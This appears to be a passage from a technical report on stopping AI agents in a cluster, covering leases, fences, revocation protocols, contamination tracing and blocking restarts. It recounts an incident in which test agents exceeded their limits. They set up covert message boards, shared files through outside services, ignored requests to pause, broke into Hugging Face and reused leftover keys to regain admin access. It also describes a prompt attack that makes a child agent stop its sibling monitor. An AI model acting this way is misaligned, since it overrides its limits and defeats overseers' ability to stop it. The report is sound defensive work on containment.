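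The lease has to be shorter than the termination target, which is measured from the moment of the fault. Suppose somebody swaps the weights just after the server has hashed the approved ones. If 0.3 seconds pass before the renewal request goes out, and enforcement takes 0.2 seconds once the lease ends, a five-second target leaves 4.5 seconds for the lease, less any clock error.

Leases create a constant load. Take 10,000 agents with five-second leases that they renew halfway through, which leaves 2.5 seconds to try again if a request gets lost:

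10,000 agents ÷ 2.5 seconds = 4,000 renewals a second

That is about 346 million renewals a day, nearly all of them for healthy agents. Since all the agents on a server share its weights, the company could issue one lease per server instead. With twenty agents per server, this would reduce the load to 200 renewals a second, but the company would then need another way to stop a single agent. If each hash takes 0.2 seconds, hashing a terabyte before each renewal would also take about 8% of the GPUs' time.

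Verifier outages are a bigger problem. When the verifier goes down, each lease has between 2.5 and 5 seconds left. A two-second outage need not stop any agents, a three-second outage stops about a fifth of them, and an outage longer than five seconds stops all 10,000. The verifier also needs spare capacity to recover. If it can handle only 4,000 requests a second and every agent sends a request as soon as the verifier returns, the last ones wait 2.5 seconds and may lose their leases.

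If the company uses both methods, an order can stop an agent quickly, and the lease still expires if the order is lost. The table assumes that each of 10,000 agents makes a call every two seconds, that orders take effect in 0.2 seconds, and that 1% of orders are lost and never resent.

| Method | Calls after the decision | Last agent stops within | Renewals per second | Outage that stops nobody |
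|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 990, then 50 every second | No limit | None | Any length |
| 5-second lease only | 18,750 | 5 s | 4,000 | Up to 2.5 s |
| Order and 5-second lease | About 1,180 | 5 s | 4,000 | Up to 2.5 s |
| Order and 30-second lease | About 2,100 | 30 s | 667 | Up to 15 s |

With the five-second lease alone, agents keep working for an average of 3.75 seconds after the decision to stop them. Adding a stop order prevents about 94% of the calls they would make in that time. A 30-second lease makes the cluster much less sensitive to outages and adds only about 900 calls when orders are lost at random. But it misses a five-second target for every agent that doesn't get the order, and an attacker who blocks all the orders can use every agent for up to 30 seconds. For agents that make payments, the company should keep the short lease and pay for a more reliable verifier.

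Where the lease is enforced matters as much as its length. Enclawed's supervisor runs on the same machine as the agent's processes. That works against an agent that can't interfere with the supervisor, but an attacker who controls the operating system could keep the processes running after the lease expires. If a tool gateway holds the lease instead, it can refuse the agent's calls even if the suspect server doesn't carry out any orders. The company also has fewer orders to deliver, perhaps one to each of five gateways instead of one to each of 10,000 agents. However, if a gateway doesn't receive its order, all the agents that use it can keep making calls until their leases expire.

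## Handling actions already under way

A company can configure its gateways to refuse every new call from the suspect agents. But in-flight actions, which the agents requested before the block, can still take effect even after the agents are killed. For example, a payment may be waiting in a queue, or a job may be about to start on another machine.

### Following one payment

Suppose an agent on the odd server asks to pay a supplier $2,000. The harness sends the request to the company's payment gateway, which checks the agent's permission and queues the request. A worker, a program that handles payments for many agents, takes the request from the queue and sends it to the bank, which accepts it and moves the money.

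| Where the request is | Does killing the agent stop it? | Who can still refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| In the harness | Yes | The gateway, the worker or the bank |
| In the queue | No | The worker or the bank |
| With the worker | No | The worker, until it sends the request, or the bank |
| On its way to the bank | No | The bank |
| Accepted by the bank | No | Nobody |

The company's 1,000 agents together make about ten payments a second. If each payment takes three seconds to get from the gateway to the bank, about 30 payments, worth $60,000 in total, are on their way at any moment. A switch that killed every agent instantly would not stop these payments, which add up to three times the $20,000 the company was prepared to lose.

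*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines the "effect frontier" as the last point at which anything can prevent an effect. For the payment, this is when the bank accepts it. If the bank offers no way to withdraw an instruction, the company's own last chance to stop the payment comes earlier, when the worker sends the request. *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, has a similar cutoff. Once the system has recorded a request as submitted, withdrawing permission blocks later requests but doesn't cancel that one.

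The worker should check the agent's permission again just before it sends the payment, because the gateway's check may be minutes old by then. In an experiment in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), coding agents running on three recent models fixed a bug and then tried to publish the fix, but the owner had silently withdrawn approval in the meantime. All twelve unapproved changes went through when the publishing service checked only that its files were in the expected state, but none did when it also checked the approval in the same step as publishing.

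This is harder when one service grants approval and another carries out the action. Santos-Grueiro's design then uses a reservation, which permits one exact action once and soon expires. If the owner withdraws approval after the first service has issued the reservation, the second can still use it until it expires. As with a lease, the reservation's lifetime plus an allowance for clock error has to fit within the termination target. If each service's clock may be 0.1 seconds off, a two-second reservation could permit a payment 2.2 seconds after the first service issued it.

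### Queues that look empty

Emptying the queue until it shows no messages does not guarantee that in-flight payments have stopped. Santos-Grueiro tested this on NATS, a system that passes messages between programs. In all 30 trials, a program that had already received a message still acted on it after a purge, even though NATS showed nothing stored or pending.

Kafka, another messaging system, had a similar problem. An administrator withdrew a program's permission to write, and every server applied the change. In all ten trials, a request that had already passed the permission check still wrote its data. In Kubernetes, a request that had already passed its check still saved its change in all 30 trials. The experiments paused each request at the worst possible moment, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

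Santos-Grueiro eliminated the late effects in all three systems, but the repairs work differently. In NATS and Kafka, the repaired system waits for earlier work to finish before it reports success. The report is then true, but the old request may still have taken effect. In Kubernetes, the repaired system checks permission again before saving and refuses the old request. Waiting is enough when an employee loses access because of a job change. If somebody has swapped the model, the company needs the system to check permission again before saving, because it doesn't want the old requests to finish.

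### What agent frameworks do when told to stop

Companies usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop and offers functions to pause or cancel it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out four guarantees that operators expect from these functions:

- **Approval:** while a run waits for a person's decision, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- **Rejection:** an action that the person rejects never takes effect.
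- **Resumption:** when the run continues, each action takes effect only once.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** after the operator sees that the run has stopped, nothing more from it takes effect.

The frameworks' documentation implies these guarantees but does not formally state them. Khan tested six frameworks with small scripted programs, and none met all four guarantees. The table shows whether an action took effect when it should not have.

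| Framework | During an approval pause | After cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Yes | Reported the timeout only after the action |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The approval failure occurs when an agent does two things in parallel. The framework pauses the branch that is waiting for approval, but the other branch carries on and its action takes effect, so the person's refusal comes too late to stop it. All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action failed this way.

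Khan also ran four live models on LangGraph, 300 times each. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. The counts differ because some models requested the actions in parallel more often than others, and the framework let the action through whenever they did. Khan had chosen three tasks that tend to produce such requests, so this rate isn't an estimate for everyday work. The main experiment studied batches that combined an action needing approval with a harmless lookup. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, 71 batches contained an action that needed approval, and none of them also contained a harmless lookup.

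These figures are little help in judging a kill switch, because nobody had tried to stop the runs. The cancellation and timeout results are more relevant. In the typical cancellation failure, a tool runs on a separate thread within the agent's process. The framework stops waiting for the thread and reports the run as cancelled, but it can't interrupt the thread, which carries out the action anyway. When Khan tried tools that the framework could interrupt, cancellation worked in the three Python frameworks tested this way but failed in LangGraph.js.

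The cancellation tests show that the failure exists, but not how often it happens. It also happens outside the laboratory, since Khan found a public report of a LlamaIndex program that ran to the end after its run was cancelled or timed out. A kill switch should therefore end the whole operating-system process, including its thread, instead of calling the framework's cancel function.

Resuming a run after a false alarm can repeat actions the agent has already taken, depending on what the framework guarantees about resumption. LangGraph and LangGraph.js restart the interrupted step from its beginning, so an agent that had made a payment in that step just before the pause could make it again.

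### SoundGate

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must go through before it takes effect. A short piece of code around each tool, called a wrapper, submits the action to the gate and carries it out only if the gate releases it. Each action has a label made up of its run and a key that stays the same if the agent repeats the request. The gate makes four checks in order:

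1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until somebody decides. Otherwise, release it.

The first check acts as a fence, rejecting any action whose permission has been withdrawn, however late it arrives. A thread that survives cancellation can still submit its payment, but the gate rejects it. In a repeat of the live experiment that sent every action through SoundGate, none of the 1,200 runs produced an effect during the pause. The gate also blocked the cancellation and timeout failures in the frameworks that had them.

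In 20 customer-service conversations, the gate released all 20 legitimate writes and added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per write, with a maximum of 3.3. That delay is easy to accept for payments, but the gate also has to keep a record of the runs the operator has cancelled, or late payments could go through after it restarts. Saving each decision to disk before replying raised the median delay to between about 7 and 11 milliseconds, depending on the load. In a crash test of this version, the gate still blocked the cancelled run's actions after restarting.

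The guarantee depends on every action going through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, that tool bypasses the gate. Khan shows that the operating system can block connections to any address except the gate's, so the unwrapped tool fails with an error. Shared files and shared memory need further restrictions.

An attacker who controls the server could also remove the wrapper, which both requests permission and carries out the action. Khan excludes compromised wrappers from the guarantee. An enforcement point meant to survive such an attack should run on another machine, so the gate should run on one that also holds the payment credentials and sends the payments.

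SoundGate also can't recall a payment after letting it through. For some payments, the company first reserves the money and later collects it. The gate treats these as separate actions, so if it blocks the collection, the reservation stays in place until somebody releases it.

### Withdrawing one source of authority

Agents may act through several systems, such as a bank, an email service and a code repository. A fence at one of them doesn't tell the company whether work is still moving towards the others. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a protocol for withdrawing a single source of authority, called a root, from all of them. For the odd server, the root could be the grant under which its twenty agents work. Each permission carries the root's epoch, a number that only goes up. The protocol has five steps:

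1. **Advance the epoch.** A central ledger moves the root from, say, epoch 7 to epoch 8. In the same step it fixes the list of systems that must respond and the list of messages already sent under epoch 7.
2. **Stop issuing permissions.** Nobody can create, pass on or extend a permission under epoch 7.
3. **Place the fences.** Each receiving system starts rejecting actions that rely on epoch 7.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message on the list must have a known outcome.
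5. **Report the result.** A verifier combines the evidence from all the systems.

Advancing the epoch doesn't stop an action that already has permission. The bank gateway will still accept a payment from epoch 7 until it places its fence, so the stop is complete only once the slowest gateway has placed its fence.

If a payment arrives at about the same time as the fence, each gateway goes by their order in its own log, so the gateways' clocks don't have to agree. If the payment came first, it stands, and the gateway issues a receipt for it after placing the fence. Otherwise, the gateway rejects the payment.

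The fourth step is needed because every system can look idle while a message is travelling between two of them. The queue may correctly report that it is empty just after sending a payment request, and the worker may correctly report that it has no work just before receiving it. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique identifier and require that

messages sent under epoch 7 = messages on the fixed list = messages with a final outcome

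The recipient may have accepted the message, a fence may have rejected it, or it may have expired. The protocol compares individual identifiers rather than totals, because the totals would still match if one message went missing and the system counted another twice.

The payment worker also serves healthy agents, so the company shouldn't shut it down. The protocol lets shared work continue if another source of authority is sufficient by itself and the system issues a new permission under that authority. If the work needed both sources, it has to stop.

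The verifier gives one of three results. "Quiescent" means that every fence is in place, every message has a known outcome, and no new action can take effect under the withdrawn authority. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still open, such as a payment held by a worker. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout never changes "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent".

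Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases, and all 17 produced the result they had specified in advance. In the most informative cases, a worker scheduled an action, acknowledged an order to cancel it, and then attempted it anyway:

| What the controller did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled only | 2 of 2 |
| Advanced the epoch, with no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Advanced the epoch and placed a fence | 0 of 2 |

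The fence also rejected the action after a restart and when a process with an outdated copy of the ledger attempted it. Most of the other cases tested record-keeping. For example, the verifier reported "indeterminate" when a fence was missing and "not quiescent" when a message was still in transit.

The comparison is good evidence that the fence, not the cancellation or the new epoch, blocks the late action. But the suite is too small and controlled to show that the protocol would be reliable in a real cluster. Zhu and Wang chose the cases by hand, so 17 successes don't yield a failure rate. They ran everything locally, with harmless records in place of real actions and without a bank or outside queue. They also didn't use the tests to show how fast the protocol is, so it is unknown whether it could reach a verdict within five seconds. A mathematical proof that the verifier never wrongly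 reports "quiescent" covers far more cases, but it assumes that the company's list includes every way the agents could act.

### Cancelling, completing and compensating

A fence deals with actions that haven't yet happened. The right response to actions that have already started depends on how far they have got and whether anyone can reverse them.

| Response | Example | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
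| Cancel | A payment still in the queue | Nothing outside the company |
| Complete | A transfer that has left one internal account but not reached the other | The finished transfer |
| Compensate | A hotel booking | A cancellation fee |
| Record and limit the damage | An email that revealed a secret | The disclosure |

Some actions, such as an internal transfer, are worse left half-finished than either completed or never started. If an agent is stopped partway through a transfer, the company should complete it. The stopped agent shouldn't do this, because its model may be the problem. A separate program can finish the transfer from the company's records, or reverse it if the request itself looks suspicious.

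Compensation means taking a new action to offset an old one, such as refunding a payment. It may fail, and other people may already have acted on the original. Zhu and Wang treat it as a separate process that needs its own authorisation. It also needs its own credentials, because the switch has revoked those the agents used.

Before compensating, the company has to find out what happened. If the connection failed after the worker sent a payment request, the bank may or may not have made the payment. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, and there is nothing to refund if no money moved. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and return the original result. For recovery after failures, *AID-Guard* accepts only services that either support idempotency keys or can record the permission and the action in one step.

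It is better to plan for these differences before the agents run. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts actions by whether it can delay or reverse them. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix lets the bookings go through at once because it can cancel them later, but holds the email until the rest of the task has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it discards the email and cancels the other bookings in reverse order. It then reports anything it couldn't clean up, such as a cancellation fee or an email already sent. *Cordon* (2026) likewise holds external actions until the whole task has passed its checks.

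In one test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that it should not have sent and released all 500 valid ones. Reversing actions was harder. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail, Atomix completed 57% of customer-service tasks without leaving anything to clean up. Restoring the agent from a saved state did about as well, at 53%, but several other methods, including compensation without the rest of Atomix, managed 7% or less. Although the failure rate was deliberately extreme, the results suggest holding an action where possible instead of relying on reversing it.

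A short hold can also protect a company while its kill switch takes effect. Suppose the termination target is five seconds, and the gateway holds every payment for five seconds before checking its fence and sending it. If somebody swaps the model at noon, the altered model's first payment can't leave until five seconds past noon. By then, a switch that meets its target has placed the fence, and the gateway refuses the payment. Suppliers are unlikely to notice the delay on legitimate payments. This works for any irreversible action that can wait that long, but not for one whose result the agent needs at once.

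### What to report when time runs out

When the five seconds are up, the operator may know that the agents' processes have ended and little else. Saying that the agents have "stopped" could mislead a bank or customer who needs to know whether more payments are coming. The three verdicts support more precise statements:

| Evidence at the deadline | Verdict | What the operator can say |
|---|---|---|
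| Every fence is in place and every message has a known outcome | Quiescent | "The agents can't cause anything further at the systems on our list. One $2,000 payment went through before the stop." |
| A worker outside the fences still holds a payment | Not quiescent | "We have ended the agents' processes, but a $2,000 payment may still go out." |
| The code repository hasn't confirmed its fence | Indeterminate | "We have blocked payments and email. We don't yet know whether the agents' code changes can still take effect." |

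Even the first statement covers only the systems on the company's list and the authority the company has withdrawn. Earlier actions may have caused harm, and other agents may already have used data from the stopped ones.

The verdict may change after the five-second deadline. Suppose the repository's confirmation arrives at seven seconds. If its log shows that the fence was in place at four seconds, the switch met its target, although "indeterminate" was the truthful answer at five. If the log shows six seconds, the switch missed its target. The company should record when each fence took effect and when it learned of this, using clocks accurate enough for both times to be compared with the time of the fault.

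If no confirmation comes, an expired lease may show that the agents can no longer act on that system. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the system has a trustworthy clock with a known maximum error and the expiry also covers any work started under the lease. Otherwise the result stays indeterminate, and the company should keep assuming that the agents might still act there.

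## Deciding which agents in a cluster to stop

Fences keep stopped agents from doing anything more, but the problem can recur if someone starts new agents that continue their work, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills on a set of security tasks, some of which may have no solution. The agents were supposed to work alone. Instead, they left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

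| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the tests and advise that there is no need to stop them. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the package server offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 6 July | A rebuilt server comes online. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | New agents set up a new message board. |
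| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19 July | After another alert, OpenAI begins stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks all new launches of the tests. |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using the main model's family, and locks the weights. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version that it had missed. |

Zhan and colleagues correctly cite the incident as a case in which halting the experiments and wiping the server did not end the activity. OpenAI launched new agents after fixing the weakness it knew about; the old ones did not restart themselves. The people leading the response did not yet realise that the message board mattered. The first new agents started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July and had a new board 19 hours later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation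 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board over the next few days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Rebuilding the server erased the old messages but did not change the models. The agents that set up the new board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs behind that model.

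Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that anyone altered the weights. The agents were running the models OpenAI had meant to test, so a hash check would have passed throughout. The incident therefore provides evidence about how to keep agents stopped, but little about attestation.

It also suggests that stopping a single agent may achieve little. The agent that started the main board later gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer agent then directed hundreds of others. Activity fell sharply only after many agents ended at the same moment early on 12 July, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process killed them, but doesn't know why.

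### How far a stop can reach

Suppose the odd server fails its check. The company can choose among at least six scopes:

| What the company stops | What it misses | Healthy work it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Other agents using the same altered model | Almost none |
| The agent and its children | Its siblings, and other agents that read its output | Children that run on an approved model and received only harmless instructions |
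| Every agent on the server | Agents elsewhere that use the server's model or read its output | Agents on the server that use a model hosted elsewhere |
| Every agent using that copy of the model | Agents that read the output | Agents that have not called the model since it changed |
| Those agents and everyone who read their output | Agents that received the output through a channel nobody records | Agents that read something harmless |
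| The whole cluster | Work already handed to outside systems | Everything, including the 980 agents on good servers |

Stopping one agent makes sense if the mismatch is in that agent's own prompt or code. If the weights in a server's memory are wrong, the company should stop every agent that uses them. In the running example, all 1,000 agents use the same approved model, but each server has its own copy, so the company would stop only that server's twenty agents. If the server also answered requests from agents elsewhere, the company would need the model gateway's records to find those agents.

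Child agents need separate attention because they may be running on a healthy server. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) found that in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents, a new child can receive its parent's entire chat history and tool settings. If the parent has picked up a malicious instruction, the child gets it too, and keeps it even if somebody later removes it from the parent. Such a child could pass its own hash check while following an altered parent's instructions.

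The number of readers can grow quickly. If each of the twenty agents sends its output to three others, and each of those sends its own to three more, the bad data has reached 260 agents. One more step brings the total to 800. (This assumes that no agent receives the data twice.)

Most existing controls cannot single out the agents that have read bad data. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. OpenAI is developing tools to halt tests by type of workload, type of agent or task. Withdrawing a root, as Zhu and Wang propose, stops whatever depends on one grant, but an agent that has read bad data usually acts under a valid grant of its own. To find that agent, the company needs a record of which agents read which data.

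### How Airlock follows bad data

Airlock, the system by Zhan and colleagues, keeps such a record. It arranges agents in a tree, in which a parent can create children but cannot give them more power than it has:

child's permissions ⊆ administrator's limits for that child ∩ parent's permissions

If a child agent can have only permissions its parent holds, a parent that may only read invoices can't create a child that pays them. But this limit doesn't prevent a child from writing a false figure into a shared file, where another agent with permission to pay may read it.

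In Airlock, a supervising program on each machine carries the agents' messages, holds their credentials and performs their actions, so it can log every read and write. A central coordinator combines the logs. It treats an agent as contaminated if the fault began in that agent, or if the agent read something from a contaminated source after that source became contaminated. If an agent receives five documents and doesn't declare which ones it used, Airlock treats all five as used.

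When an alert arrives, Airlock traces the bad data forward and responds in one of two ways. **Full quarantine** pauses every contaminated agent and holds its output and pending actions. The **optimized cut** lets contaminated agents keep working where possible but blocks every route from them to an action the operator has marked as protected, such as a payment.

Each possible block has a cost, which roughly reflects the healthy work it would interrupt. Airlock looks for the cheapest set of blocks that closes every route, a standard problem called a minimum cut. It counts a block only if the order can arrive before the harmful action:

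time now + planning allowance + delivery time < earliest time of the action

Zhan and colleagues set the allowance to 50 milliseconds and the delivery time to 400 milliseconds, so a block counts only if the action is more than 450 milliseconds away.

Because agents keep working while these orders travel, Airlock adds temporary holds. It releases the holds it doesn't need only after every machine has confirmed its orders and the coordinator has read the logs up to that point. Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no contaminated agent can complete a protected action after this confirmation. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that finish earlier.

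### The smart-home comparison

In one test, a planning agent wrote a device schedule with a wrong entry. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and switched a lamp. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices without reading the schedule. The table gives averages over five runs in which the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands after the alert | Answers based on the bad schedule | Healthy automation commands |
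|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the bad schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule had no effect because the assistant had already read it. Full quarantine did no better here than stopping the team, since the team happened to include every contaminated agent. The optimized cut protected the lamp but let almost all the wrong answers through, because the operator had not marked answers as protected. A company whose agents advise customers might well want to protect answers too.

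When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule worked best. It prevented every wrong command and kept all 45 answers correct, while both versions of Airlock averaged nine correct answers. Likewise, a company that catches altered weights before anyone uses their output doesn't need to trace anything.

Airlock's advantage was clearer in 54 runs of more complicated workflows, in which seven agents worked across three sites:

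| Response | Runs with no bad action after the alert | Median healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty agent's output | 3 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task downstream in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 54 | 100% |

"Healthy work kept" is the share of at-risk healthy work that finished without anyone having to redo it. Stopping everything downstream kept much less healthy work than full quarantine did, because it also stopped many tasks that could have received bad data but hadn't.

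The two versions of Airlock, full quarantine and the optimized cut, differed by an average of 4.3 percentage points in matched runs, which could be due to chance. Full quarantine needed fewer than half as many control messages. But when contaminated agents kept creating new agents, full quarantine preserved 54% of the healthy work, while the optimized cut preserved 100% in all ten runs.

Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 trials, most with one wrong booking, in which language models prepared real rooms from a shared calendar. Neither version of Airlock let a wrong protected action through after the alert. When the error reached every meeting room, the assistant could not answer any of six questions under full quarantine, but it answered five correctly under the optimized cut.

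### Where Airlock could fail

Airlock allows 400 milliseconds for delivery, which can be far too short. The slowest 1% of commands to the busiest site took 2,299 milliseconds or more. If a payment is due in one second, Airlock may rely on a block that arrives after the payment has gone through. The confirmation step would reveal this but could not undo the payment. When Zhan and colleagues deliberately delayed commands by four seconds, the version that took deadlines into account still let no bad actions through, but it took a median of 6.17 seconds to confirm containment, too long for a five-second target. A version that ignored deadlines let a bad action through in one of twelve runs.

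A company could assume slower deliveries when choosing its blocks. Fewer blocks would then count as arriving in time. Airlock might therefore have to interrupt more healthy work, and it would find no block that worked for some imminent actions.

Airlock also assumes that agents do not adapt to evade it and that every message and action passes through its supervising programs. Neither assumption held in the OpenAI incident. The agents looked for new ways to communicate, and METR found that some had shared files through outside services. A record limited to approved channels would not have included those exchanges.

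Airlock can detect when an agent exceeds its permissions or time limit, but other alerts must come from outside and identify where the fault began. In the main comparisons, the experimenters supplied a correct alert. When the alert identified only a symptom, Airlock traced the data backward. In each of 36 runs, it ranked the agent with the symptom first and the true source second. Starting containment from the top-ranked agent alone failed in nine of those runs because the source had also sent data to other branches.

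The prototype also scales poorly. With 63 agents at 63 simulated sites, the coordinator fell 52 to 91 seconds behind in reading the logs. Across the 22 runs of the large-scale test, it never wrongly reported containment, but in 21 of them at least one bad action occurred after the alert. Zhan and colleagues put the prototype's limit at roughly ten agents on three machines, so it is far from ready for 1,000 agents on fifty machines.

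### Dating the contamination

Airlock can tell from a hash mismatch where the fault began, but not when. Somebody may have changed the weights at any time since the last good check, so the company should treat everything that copy has produced since then as suspect. The suspect period starts when the server hashed the weights for that check, not when the verifier received the report.

Twenty agents that each call the model every two seconds produce ten outputs a second. If the last good hash is five seconds old when the stop takes effect, 50 outputs are suspect. If the platform has been reusing a hash that is four hours old, it has 144,000 outputs to trace. Frequent checks are therefore useful even where a slow stop would be acceptable, because they leave fewer healthy agents under suspicion.

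Many of the suspect outputs will have come from the approved weights. If the change was equally likely at any moment between the two checks, about half of them did, on average. The hashes don't show which ones, but a record of writes to the model's memory might show when the change happened.

Some passed checks can't serve as the starting point. A random sample of 300 chunks will probably miss a small edit, so passing it doesn't clear the earlier output. Even a full hash doesn't clear it if an attacker swapped the weights and restored the originals between checks. If investigators find signs of a swap, they should start from the last time somebody rebuilt the server from a trusted source.

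The tracing also can't rely on the odd server's own logs. Airlock depends on the operating system and the supervising program on every machine being uncompromised, but whoever changed the weights may control both. The company should use the logs of the other 49 servers and the gateways to find out what they received from the odd server. If one of those logs has a gap, the company should treat the agents concerned as contaminated until it knows otherwise.

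The company should first stop all twenty agents on the odd server, without waiting for a trace. It could then briefly hold payments and other irreversible actions across the cluster while it finds which other agents read suspect data. In the workflow tests, blocking all protected actions prevented harm in every run, but leaving the block in place lost about a third of the healthy work. Once the trace is complete, the company can release the agents that read nothing suspect and keep the others from acting. Stopping the whole cluster makes sense if the records are too incomplete to trust, or if failures on several servers point to a shared attack.

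### Who may stop whom

An agent that can stop other agents can also misuse that power. Cai and colleagues propose that, by default, one agent may stop another only if it has the power to stop agents and is either the other's direct parent or the main agent at the top of the tree.

OpenClaw did not enforce this rule. Cai and colleagues showed that a child agent with its own ongoing conversation could end a sibling's task when told to in ordinary language. The attack required no software flaw and worked with models from several companies. The sibling might be the agent that checks the others' work, so one compromised agent could remove its own monitor. The attack requires long-lived child agents that people can talk to, which two other frameworks in the study, Hermes and Agent Zero, don't offer.

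Cai and colleagues' remedy is a central registry of what each agent may do. A program outside the model checks the registry before every stop and refuses if the target isn't a child of the agent requesting it. The registry fixes each agent's powers when that agent is created, so a compromised agent can't later grant itself more.

Under that rule, if attestation fails because the main agent's model was altered, that agent is still allowed to stop every healthy agent in the tree, and none of them is allowed to stop it. The order to stop should therefore come from a service outside the tree. A failed check should also cancel the altered agent's permission to stop others. If the registry's entries are fixed, the program that enforces it could instead refuse all requests from any agent on the server that failed the check.

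Informal requests between agents are no substitute for an automatic kill switch. In the OpenAI incident, some agents waited when another asked the group to hold, but OpenAI also quotes a complaint that others had ignored requests to pause.

People also need clear authority. OpenAI plans to define who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Under its new procedure, responders should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Axios reports that OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

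### Blocking restarts

A stopped agent can come back in several ways, and each needs its own block.

| What starts the new agent | How to block it |
|---|---|
| The scheduler restarts a dead process | Turn off restarts for the affected jobs and send the server no new work |
| A queue gives the unfinished task to another agent | Hold every task that a suspect agent created or had begun |
| A parent creates a replacement | Refuse requests from suspect parents to create agents |
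| A person or program launches a new batch | Refuse to load the unapproved weights on any server |

The last block has to cover every copy. OpenAI shut down its main research model and the models derived from it, but missed one little-used version for six days. It also encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026). Covering every copy is easier for a company with a list of approved hashes, because a server can refuse any model that isn't on the list, including copies nobody knows about.

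If a restart happens anyway, the new agent should have no permission to act. Zhu and Wang's protocol ensures this for an agent that returns with its old grant, because the company has retired that grant's epoch.

Blocking the altered weights isn't enough if the stopped agents have left instructions or keys behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator access. A new agent on the approved model could find an altered agent's notes and continue that agent's plan. Before restarting anything, the company should replace every credential the suspect agents could reach and set aside the files and messages they wrote after the last good hash.

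Agents that read those messages may still have them in memory. Cai and colleagues suggest a shared log in which a parent agent can mark information as withdrawn. Its children would check the log before using that information. Airlock doesn't repair memory. In the smart home, the assistant gave no correct answers after the late alert, whichever response was used, because the bad schedule was already in its conversation history.

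Restoring agents from a state saved before the last good hash would remove the bad data, but the agents can then repeat actions they already took. When Zhan and colleagues tested this kind of rollback in LangGraph, the rerun repeated 25 external actions. The company should therefore compare the saved state with the bank's and other services' records before letting the agents continue.

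## What a safe degraded mode should preserve

After stopping the right agents, the company has to decide what keeps running until it knows why attestation failed. Switching everything off is simple, but it can cause harm. If the agents run a building's cooling or monitor patients, someone else has to take over at once.

### Defining the safe state

It is better to define a safe state by what must remain true than by which machines are off. For the company with fifty servers, four conditions would cover most of it:

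- The stopped agents can't cause any new effect.
- The company has a record of every pending action.
- Something trustworthy controls whatever people depend on.
- Staff can see what is happening and give orders.

Cutting power to the whole cluster stops the agents from acting, but it may also erase the record of pending actions and leave equipment without a controller.

Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* reproduces a control from the US government's catalogue of security controls that requires a system to fail into a known state and preserve certain information. Each organisation has to specify the state, the failures covered and the information to save. According to the accompanying guidance, a safe state should help prevent injury and destruction of property, and the saved information should make restarting easier. The EU AI Act also refers to a safe state.

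A safe degraded mode is easy to specify for a cluster of coding agents. If the agents halt in the middle of an edit, the unfinished code stays in a separate branch and the programmers lose an afternoon of work. The main exception is an agent that is changing a live system, for example by moving a database to a new format. If that agent halts, a separate program should finish the change or reverse it.

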